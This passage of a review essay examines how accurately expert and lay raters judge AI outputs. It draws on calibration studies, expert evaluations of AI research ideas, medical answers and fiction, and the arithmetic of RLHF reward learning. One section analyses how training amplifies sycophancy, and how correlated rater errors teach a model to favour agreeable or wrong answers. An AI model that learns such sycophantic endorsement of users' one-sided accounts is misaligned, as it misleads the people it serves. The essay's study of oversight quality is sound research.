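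These objections weaken the case that a special mental bias causes the hard-easy effect. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies using two-choice general-knowledge questions, the effect almost disappeared after they corrected for luck and for distortions at the ends of the scale. They also found that randomly chosen questions gave different results from questions chosen by researchers, and that difficulty alone didn't explain the difference.

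Some overconfidence probably remains. Harvey (1997) reports that it persists even when researchers choose representative questions, and argues that critics who blame random error are describing a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. The objection also only partly applies to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment. They set the difficulty beforehand, so lucky scores can't account for most of the 23.6-point gap in accuracy, and they told the secretaries who chose the questions to avoid deceptive ones. Errors at the ends of the scale could still explain some of the low sensitivity.

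Experiments that ask people for a range avoid the 50% floor. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that people's ranges, which should have missed the true value only 2% of the time, missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Moore and Healy call this excessive certainty *overprecision* and conclude that it is more persistent than overestimating one's performance or rank.

If raters report 80% confidence but are right only 60% of the time, their ratings mislead a developer whether the cause is bias, noise or trick questions. The cause still affects the remedy. Repeated ratings can average out random errors, but they won't correct errors from a cue that fails on a whole class of outputs. If training has made wrong answers look like good ones, the raters' ordinary work may contain many trick questions of the kind that critics wanted to remove from the experiments.

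### Feedback and reflection in medical training

If confidence is a poor guide on hard cases, people might learn to do better by seeing their mistakes. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom finished the experiment. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options for each. About a third received no feedback, about a third learned whether they were right, and the rest saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

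| | Easy X-rays | Difficult X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 6.34 | 5.41 |
| Variance in accuracy that confidence explained | 18% | 2% |
| – after no feedback | 6% | 1% |
| – after right-or-wrong feedback | 11% | 2% |
| – after feedback with an explanation | 22% | 1% |

On the easy X-rays, more confident interns tended to be more accurate, especially if they had received explanations. On the difficult ones, an intern's confidence barely predicted accuracy, with or without feedback. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, confidence fell by 9 points while accuracy fell by 25. That gives a sensitivity of 0.37, the same as for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained group.

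The contrast is less certain than it looks, because only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult, so an intern could score only 0, 1 or 2 on them. A score that coarse would correlate weakly with almost anything. Feedback also raised accuracy on the whole test, from 0.49 without it to 0.65 or 0.68 with it. Staal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the interns became better at judging their own ability or just better at reading X-rays.

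Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) used more difficult cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. Sixty-nine trainee general practitioners diagnosed 12 written cases and averaged 42% of the available marks. Half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each case, which didn't improve their calibration and made them more underconfident about the diagnoses they got right.

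Trainees who received no feedback reported a mean confidence of 6.49 out of 9 when they were right and 5.30 when they were wrong. With feedback, the means were 5.90 and 5.11, so the gap was 0.79 points instead of 1.19. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the trainees saw their mistakes and became more cautious about all their answers. Feedback of this kind could make raters sound suitably modest but make their confidence less useful for finding errors.

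Thinking longer about a case has a similar limit. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues showed 12 photographs of skin lesions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil (*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 2019). After a quick first diagnosis, one group listed the evidence for and against it, did the same for two alternatives, and then gave a final answer. The other group spent the time on a crossword.

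Diagnostic accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.7% among the students who reflected and fell from 40.5% to 38.4% in the crossword group. Part of the final difference was there from the start, and the researchers had assigned whole teaching groups instead of randomising individual students. Reflection had no detectable effect on confidence or calibration.

Students got 69.1% of the easier photographs right with 67.7% confidence, and 19.9% of the harder ones with 55.9% confidence. On the harder photographs they were overconfident by about 36 points, and reflection didn't reduce this. The researchers sorted the photographs by the students' own scores, a practice Juslin and colleagues criticise. But with 61 students, luck would move the score on any one photograph by only about 5 or 6 points, so it can't explain most of the 49-point gap in accuracy.

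The scale is a more serious problem. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and someone who has no idea may tick the middle. The researchers would then record a confidence of about 55%, very close to the figure for the harder photographs. The students may not have believed they were more likely to be right than wrong, but anyone who read their ratings as probabilities would conclude that they did. Staal and colleagues raise the same concern about their interns, and the 118 internists described earlier gave similarly uninformative ratings.

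Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 articles from the wider medical literature. Together, the 33 that analysed calibration also provide little evidence that confidence matches accuracy at any level of experience. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Aiyer and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the studies, and most of the 77 used written cases, so the review is better evidence of how common poor calibration is in such experiments than of how large the problem is in hospitals.

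### What is a stated confidence worth?

When judges have practised a familiar task with good feedback, their stated confidence can be nearly accurate, as it is for weather forecasters. On unfamiliar tasks, it is usually too high. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of familiar comparisons and states 80% confidence, then moves to unfamiliar outputs and is right on only 55%. If confidence falls by 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost, it would drop about 9 points to 71%, leaving the rater overconfident by 16 points. The 0.37 figure comes from quiz questions, so a developer would have to measure it again for raters.

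Confidence can still help rank judgments by how likely they are to be right, even when the exact probabilities are wrong. When Cartocci and colleagues scored doctors only on whether they could tell melanoma from other spots, the doctors were right 78.1% of the time when they felt confident and 61.4% when they didn't. About 58% of the lesions in the image collection weren't melanoma. If the doctors saw a similar mix, their unconfident judgments were only slightly more accurate than always answering "not melanoma", while their confident ones were much more accurate. A developer could use confidence to help decide how much a rating should count. On harder cases the ranking can fail too, as it may have for the interns.

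People seem most likely to recognise their limits when a case is visibly unusual. Some studies in Aiyer and colleagues' review found that experienced clinicians were better at identifying complex cases and lowered their confidence accordingly. The signs are even clearer for a programmer asked about inheritance tax, because the whole topic is outside their field.

Looking for contrary evidence may help too. In one study in the review, clinicians who had to consider alternative diagnoses became more accurate and better calibrated, whereas vague instructions to reflect didn't help. But the Brazilian students were explicitly told to look for evidence against their diagnosis and remained just as overconfident on the hardest photographs, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognise that evidence. For the same reason, letting raters decline a comparison will help when they notice a gap in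 their knowledge, but many gaps will go unnoticed.

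## How well do experts judge AI outputs that are new to them?

In the most direct test so far, researchers rated AI-written research ideas above human ones, but that lead disappeared once other researchers had tried the ideas out. Most other studies of experts judging AI outputs measure only how often the experts agree. Experts may disagree because one of them lacks a relevant fact and makes an error, in which case learning the fact should change that expert's verdict. But they may also know the same facts and want different things from an answer, and then they can disagree without anyone being wrong.

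### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 79 reviewers scored research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. NLP researchers wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the others. The reviewers didn't know who had written each idea, and they gave the AI ideas higher scores on average.

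For the follow-up, the study's organisers gave each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, picked at random from the topics that person preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote up their results as a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the mean scores out of 10.

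| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones, and scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead on expected effectiveness to 0.66 points behind, although with only 43 ideas, that final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first reviewers overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

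The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Perhaps the reviewers recognised earlier work more easily once they saw the details, or perhaps disappointing results lowered all their scores.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas looked better at first. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. One praised an AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who tested the idea had to use an automatic evaluation instead, and a later reviewer criticised this. Six AI ideas and no human ones lost a planned human evaluation. A human author who proposes such a study has probably thought about who would pay for it, so an ambitious plan may be a better sign in a human proposal than in an AI one. But these lost evaluations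 explain only a small part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores, which still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

Poor work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both sets of projects almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. However, the researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the others, which may have weakened those projects somewhat.

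All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so the result may not hold for chemistry or even for other kinds of AI research. Another 23 people started the task and didn't finish, though only one of them stopped because the idea was too vague. A repeat today could find a much smaller gap, because newer models may write ideas that work better and reviewers may have learned to discount ambitious plans. It could also find a larger gap if newer models have become better at writing ideas that sound promising.

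### Did the reviewers judge human ideas accurately?

The average scores for human ideas fell little, if at all, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.63 points. The scores before and after came from two panels drawn from similar people, with only some reviewers on both. Because the study didn't follow the same judges throughout, it doesn't establish that reviewers can judge human ideas but not AI ones.

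An average can also be accurate when the individual scores are wrong. Suppose reviewers give two ideas 3 and 7, and after the experiments the ideas earn 7 and 3. The average is still 5, but the reviewers favored the wrong idea. Something like this seems to have happened with the human ideas, where the correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the experiments was only 0.02. With 19 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.47, so the reviewers may have had some ability to pick winners, but these data provide no evidence of it.

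One possible explanation is that NLP researchers have seen many human ideas tried, so they can judge how well these ideas work on average, even if they can't say which will succeed. If AI ideas have more of the features that usually accompany a good proposal, the same experience would lead researchers to share the error of scoring AI ideas too high overall.

Feedback raters usually compare two AI outputs, though, and an error that raised both scores equally would cancel out, so what matters is whether raters can tell better AI outputs from worse ones. Among the 24 AI ideas, expected effectiveness had a correlation of 0.17 with later effectiveness, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. The reviewers showed little ability to rank either AI or human ideas, so they may have been no worse at ranking the AI ones.

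A test with known answers supports this reading. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of human-written ideas from conference papers and asked 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, which idea had performed better in the published experiments. Most of the researchers had published on their assigned topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance.

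Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had guessed. If five people flip coins, each will match the majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps to form it. The little agreement the researchers had beyond chance didn't make them accurate.

The ideas did contain useful cues. After Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, it predicted 77% of 1,585 new pairs correctly, and 64.4% of the 45 that the researchers judged. The untrained version was close to chance. The researchers had probably never learned from thousands of results in quick succession, as the trained model did. Like Tetlock's political experts, they had little forecasting skill to begin with, so moving to unfamiliar cases could not have reduced it much.

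### When raters work near their specialty

Developers who can't find a specialist in the exact subject often hire someone from a related one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference this makes, using long AI-written reports with citations that answered computer-science questions.

Hwang and colleagues had only five raters. In the *near-expert* condition, four of them each judged reports on five existing questions within or near their field. In the *deep-expert* condition, all five raters each wrote five questions about subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. For each question, the rater read three reports, ranked them, and scored their relevance, coverage and citations. Hwang and colleagues turned these ratings into pairwise comparisons and checked how often an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the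 same result.

| Rater and AI judge agreed on | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred report | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance to the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what the answer needed | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations supported their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The AI judge matched the near-experts better than the deep experts on overall preference, but not on relevance, where it matched the deep experts better. With only 60 comparisons by near-experts and 75 by deep experts, the 8-point gap in overall preference could easily be chance even if every comparison were independent. They weren't, because three comparisons came from each ranking and a handful of people made them all.

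The raters then reviewed 151 passages where they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their answer about 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often and deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Hwang and colleagues report that this difference between the groups is statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but they tested it as if the 151 decisions were independent, although at most five people made them.

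Deferring can be reasonable, since a rater who knows less about a subject should change their mind more often when someone gives a good reason. Switching improved the near-experts' answers only if the AI judge was right, and nobody had an independent answer to check against.

The questions also changed between conditions. A question someone writes about their own research may be harder to answer than one from an existing set, and Hwang and colleagues had to replace one of the AI systems. Deep experts may therefore have agreed less with the AI judge because they knew more, because the reports were different, or because they had firmer opinions about their own subject. Knowledge probably explains some of the gap, but the raters also applied the same criteria differently, with some caring more about citations and others about relevance or coverage.

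Still, the pattern suggests a risk for developers who choose raters by their agreement with an AI judge. If deep experts disagree with the judge because they notice more, this method would favour less observant raters.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales together, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

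Their agreement was very low. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how far differences in ratings reflect differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers often treat anything below 0.40 as poor. In simplified form, the measure is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The top line is the variation between answers. The bottom line adds the variation between strict and lenient raters, and whatever is left over.

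The intraclass correlation can be low just because one rater is stricter than another. Suppose two raters put every answer in the same order, but one always scores 1.5 points lower. If each rater's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the intraclass correlation is only 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.125) = 0.18, even though the raters would make the same choice in every pairwise comparison.

The quality with the lowest figure was whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system, and much of the disagreement on it came from differences in how strict the raters were. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and averaged 1.69 points below the most lenient rater. In an interview, the psychiatrist said they gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient rater was satisfied if an answer didn't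 claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

More medical information probably wouldn't change either psychiatrist's view, so they differ in their standards. The strict rater's rule explains that rater's scores well, since very few answers contained the reminder. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that each psychiatrist applied a coherent philosophy. Jafari and colleagues report that the strict rater gave the highest scores for potential harm, which would fit a consistently critical view. But they also say that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would mean this rater saw the least harm.

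People may also misdescribe how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored AI-generated business proposals and later wrote down their criteria. The researchers used one editing method to make a small language model imitate each expert. When they added the expert's criteria to basic information about their background, the model matched seven of the nine experts less well. The model may have used the criteria badly, but Lin and colleagues also suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or that they had rationalised their scores. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings afterwards.

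Pairwise comparisons remove differences in how strictly people score, but not differences in what they value. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) uses data from clinicians who compared two AI answers to difficult medical cases. Their agreement on which answer was safer was only 0.306 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The number doesn't show whether the clinicians missed different dangers or disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

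*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports an even less informative result. Experts who scored AI-written research plans had a negative intraclass correlation, and the gap between the two kinds of plan was smaller than the typical disagreement about a single plan. The researchers couldn't tell whether the scoring form, too little training or real ambiguity caused the disagreement. Agreement would also be low if all the plans were about equally good, because the experts would have little difference to detect.

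### What physicians disagree about

A much larger dataset on physicians comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians read an answer and marked whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

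The physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people giving random verdicts in those proportions would agree on about 65% of cases. By this rough calculation, the physicians achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. HealthBench reports lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives more weight to the rarer verdict.

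Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. The gaps between the three psychiatrists, by contrast, were large. A rater's strictness may affect yes-or-no verdicts on a specific criterion less than ratings on a five-point scale, though the groups and tasks differ in many other ways.

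The most useful finding is about information the user had left out. Another group of physicians had labelled many of the questions by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

When the question left out details about the patient, physicians may have filled the gaps with different assumptions. A better doctor would lack the same details. Physicians apparently disagreed no more than usual about answers to questions that medicine can't settle, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of it may be inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments.

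Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. This is only weak evidence that experts judge as well outside familiar fields. The data don't record the physicians' specialties, so the researchers guessed them from the cases each physician had judged. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in their assigned specialty. The researchers acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real difference. Physicians could also agree more outside their specialty if they all made the same mistake.

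Asking people about facts and importance separately can help show what they disagree about. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed comments that human and AI reviewers had written about papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time, but agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time. They seem to have agreed on the facts but applied different standards for significance.

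That conclusion depends on how agreement is measured. The scientists chose between two verdicts on correctness and three on significance, so they were more likely to agree on correctness by chance. Most comments also seem to have received the same verdict on correctness. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, so agreement is no longer higher for correctness. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.82 and 0.44, so the gap remains. Neither measure shows whether the scientists were right.

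The scientists agreed with each other about the correctness of AI comments at least as often as they did about human ones (87.6% against 84.7%). This doesn't support the idea that AI authorship by itself makes experts disagree more when they judge short comments on a paper they have read.

### Expert and lay raters

If knowledge matters, people with relevant training should notice things that others miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Users Cannot See*, using AI replies to Reddit posts in which people described their troubles. GPT-5.6 answered each post in its usual manner, as a friend, and as a therapist. The researchers were especially interested in *endorsement*, meaning that a reply agrees with the user's account of what caused a problem or who was to blame.

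Two trained annotators from a university counselling programme both found endorsement in 30 instances. Lay raters had the definition and knew to look for endorsement, but a majority of them found it in only 18 of the 30, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. When both trained annotators said endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

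This looks like a lack of skill, although the trained annotators aren't a perfect standard. Their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40 on a version of kappa, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing. The 30 instances are those on which both agreed, so they were probably clearer than average. Lay people may also distinguish sympathy from agreement differently.

Lay raters found the three reply styles about equally helpful, with mean scores of 2.73 to 2.87 out of 4. In the larger set of replies, those in the friend style contained more endorsement than those in the therapist style. A person who finds an agreeable reply helpful is right about their own preference, but a developer would be wrong to take a good helpfulness score as evidence that the reply didn't reinforce a one-sided story. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether such replies harmed anyone.

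Fiction gives the clearest case of differing standards. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind comparison of short excerpts that trained writers and AI models wrote in the style of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers.

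| AI excerpt chosen for writing quality | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| Model further trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The first row is calculated from the odds ratios in the study. With ordinary prompting, the two groups had opposite preferences about quality, and no external standard could show that either group was wrong. The trained readers agreed moderately (kappa 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08), so general readers don't seem to share a standard.

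The readers also judged which excerpt was closer to the named author's style, a question where knowledge could matter more. General readers chose the prompted AI excerpt about half the time, while trained readers chose it about 29% of the time. Someone who doesn't know an author's work well has little basis for judging the style. But the trained readers' choices may also reflect taste they shared with the writers of the human excerpts, since they came from the same group, although nobody judged their own excerpt.

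Training the models on an author's books made both groups prefer the AI excerpts. It also removed many of the signs of AI writing, and a detection program flagged 3% of the excerpts, down from 97%. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers had disliked excerpts with those signs, partly because those excerpts contained more clichés. So the trained readers' strong preference for human writing depended on features that a developer could remove for a median cost of $81 per author.

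*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) gives a small but clearer example of missing knowledge. Two people used the same written criteria to judge whether AI images of objects were culturally appropriate, but only one had run workshops with members of the communities concerned. The other didn't know the context behind one criterion and read it as forbidding all embellishment. A short explanation would probably have changed that person's verdicts, but it wouldn't make the two groups of readers like the same prose.

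### The missing experiment

No study here has both the known answers and the fair comparison with familiar outputs needed to show that experts generally become less accurate when AI outputs are new to them.

| Study | Known answers | Familiar outputs for comparison | Most likely reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Review scores after the experiments | Human ideas | Missing knowledge of what would work |
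| Wen and colleagues | Published results | All ideas were human-written | Missing knowledge of what would work |
| Hwang and colleagues | None | Questions from the raters' own research | Both knowledge and standards |
| Jafari and colleagues | None | None | Differing standards |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | None | Only a guess at each specialty | Partly missing details about the patient |
| Chi and colleagues | Two annotators' shared verdict | None | Probably missing skill, perhaps standards |
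| Chakrabarty and colleagues | None | None | Standards on quality, perhaps knowledge on style |

These results support the narrower claim that experts can make the same error in favour of AI-written work, and that their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. They don't show how much accuracy a rater loses on unfamiliar AI outputs. The studies of chess players and doctors make some loss likely, but those judges were skilled at familiar cases, unlike the NLP researchers who compared pairs of ideas.

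The missing experiment would give the same raters matched familiar and unfamiliar outputs with known answers. It could borrow the design of the chess study on openings. Number theorists and topologists, for instance, would each compare AI-written proofs from both fields. Let $A_{gs}$ be the accuracy of group $g$ on subject $s$, with 1 for number theory and 2 for topology. The average loss outside a rater's own field is then

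$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{11} - A_{12}) + (A_{22} - A_{21})\right]$$

Suppose the number theorists are right on 80% of the number theory comparisons and 60% of the topology ones, while the topologists are right on 75% in topology and 62% in number theory. The number theorists lose 20 percentage points outside their field and the topologists lose 13, so the average loss is 16.5 points. If everyone's accuracy on the topology comparisons were 10 points lower, the number theorists' loss would grow by 10 and the topologists' would shrink by 10, leaving the average unchanged.

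Some of the proofs should be written by people and matched to the AI proofs by subject and type of error. Researchers could then see whether raters judge proofs less accurately when the kind of author is unfamiliar, even if they know the subject. Raters should also state their confidence, to show whether they notice when their judgment is less accurate.

A study would need about 290 independent judgments of familiar outputs, and as many of unfamiliar ones, to detect a fall from 80% to 70% with reasonable reliability. Thirty raters who each judged ten outputs of each kind would provide roughly that many. In practice the study would need more, because judgments by the same person, or of the same proof, tend to be similar.

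Establishing the correct answers would take most of the work in an experiment on this question. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of researchers' work to try out 43 ideas. Code and formal proofs take less work to check, so an experiment could use those and withhold the test results or the proof checker's output until the raters had chosen. But the result might not carry over to research plans and informal arguments, where unfamiliarity could reduce raters' accuracy by a different amount.

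## What does a model learn from raters who are often wrong?

Even without that experiment, we can work out what a model would learn from raters at any given level of accuracy. This depends mostly on whether the raters are right more than half the time and whether they make the same mistakes as each other.

### From votes to rewards

The formula that links reward scores to raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is

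$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%. To find the gap that fits a given share of votes $p$ for A, turn the formula round:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and many raters compare the two. If 85% of them choose A, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If 60% choose A, the gap is only 0.41. If 45% choose A, it is −0.20, so the worse answer gets the higher reward.

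Training then magnifies the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal case in which training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the original model. In this case, training multiplies the odds that the model writes A instead of B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$. The table assumes $\lambda = 0.2$ and a model that wrote the two answers equally often before training.

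| Raters who choose the better answer | Reward gap | Better answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.73 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

In the middle row, the trained model picks the better answer far more often than its raters did. Real training is less exact, but this effect explains how developers can get good models from mediocre ratings. The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes when raters are right less than half the time. Raters who are right 45% of the time cut the better answer's share from 50% to 27%. A developer therefore needs to estimate whether the raters' accuracy on that kind of output is above or below 50%.

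The formula can also give the same gap of 0.41 whether raters are mostly guessing about two very different answers or experts see that two answers are almost equally good.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

An accuracy of 60% can come from raters who make independent slips, or from raters who all follow a cue that is right 60% of the time. Independent slips are random error, which shrinks the reward gap between two answers but doesn't change which one gets the higher reward. If a random fifth of the votes from our 85%-accurate raters were reversed, 71% would favour the better answer, and the gap would fall from 1.73 to 0.90. More votes wouldn't restore the original gap, but they would make it more certain that the better answer deserves the higher reward.

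When a shared error makes raters right less than half the time, adding more votes makes the model learn the wrong answer more firmly. Majority voting is the simplest example.

| Independent raters voting | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Training on many verdicts from panels of five would nearly double the reward gap, from 0.41 to 0.77 for the better raters and from −0.20 to −0.38 for the worse ones.

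These figures assume that, for a given kind of comparison, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose instead that all five raters follow the same cue on half of the comparisons, and so give the same verdict, but judge independently on the other half. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is then right 64% of the time instead of 68%. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time instead of 41%. If the five always give the same verdict, the majority is right exactly as often as a single rater.

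Correlation of this kind only wastes money, but a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar outputs can make pooled judgments less accurate than a single rater's. Suppose raters are right on 90% of familiar comparisons and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and see equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 60%, so pooling their votes seems safe. But a majority vote of five independent raters is right on 99% of the familiar comparisons and 16% of the unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average to 58%. Almost all of the errors are on the outputs that the developer understands least.

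Correlated errors also make a dataset look larger than it is. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, then $N$ ratings are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about 48 independent raters. They suspect that stressful working conditions push raters' choices in a common direction. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among feedback raters, but the algebra holds whatever the cause.

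The reward model learns the raters' average judgment, including any bias they share. This is a separate problem from correlation between raters, which makes the average less precise. Even a small shared bias can matter. If a shared habit moves the vote on two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, the reward gap is 0.12. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the favoured answer's share of the model's outputs rises from 50% to 65%.

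Experiments with deliberately damaged data fit this account fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. The model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.757 when half were. Its score fell to about chance, 0.532, only when all were random. A random label is often right by luck, so the half-random data still favoured the better answers.

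Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels instead of randomising them. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the reward model, halved the average reward gap. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it.

Those close pairs aren't necessarily the ones people find unfamiliar. Still, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so real errors probably cluster too. An experiment that spreads errors evenly may make reward models look more robust than they are.

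A developer might not notice the damage. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's measured accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. For every model, the chosen answer's score rose with the number of candidates, even for a model trained on pure noise, whose picks were no better than random ones.

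### Why a formula can beat the person it copies

Formulas that imitate clinicians show how a reward model might become more accurate than its raters. Each formula in *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) copied one clinician's way of diagnosing patients from test scores, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied, though usually only slightly.

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
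|---|---|
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average formula copying one clinician | 0.31 |
| Pooled judgment of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Formula copying the pooled judgment | 0.33 |
| Best weighted sum of the test scores | 0.46 |

Goldberg explains the result by splitting a clinician's accuracy into parts. Apart from a small term for skill that a weighted sum can't capture, it is

$$r_{\text{clinician}} \approx G \times R_e \times R_s$$

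Here $R_e$ is how well the test scores can predict the diagnosis, $G$ is how closely the clinician's weights match the best ones, and $R_s$ is how consistently the clinician applies them. For the average clinician, the product is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the small extra term brings the total to about 0.28. A formula is perfectly consistent, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.31. This is higher than the clinician's 0.28 even though the formula lacks the clinician's extra skill.

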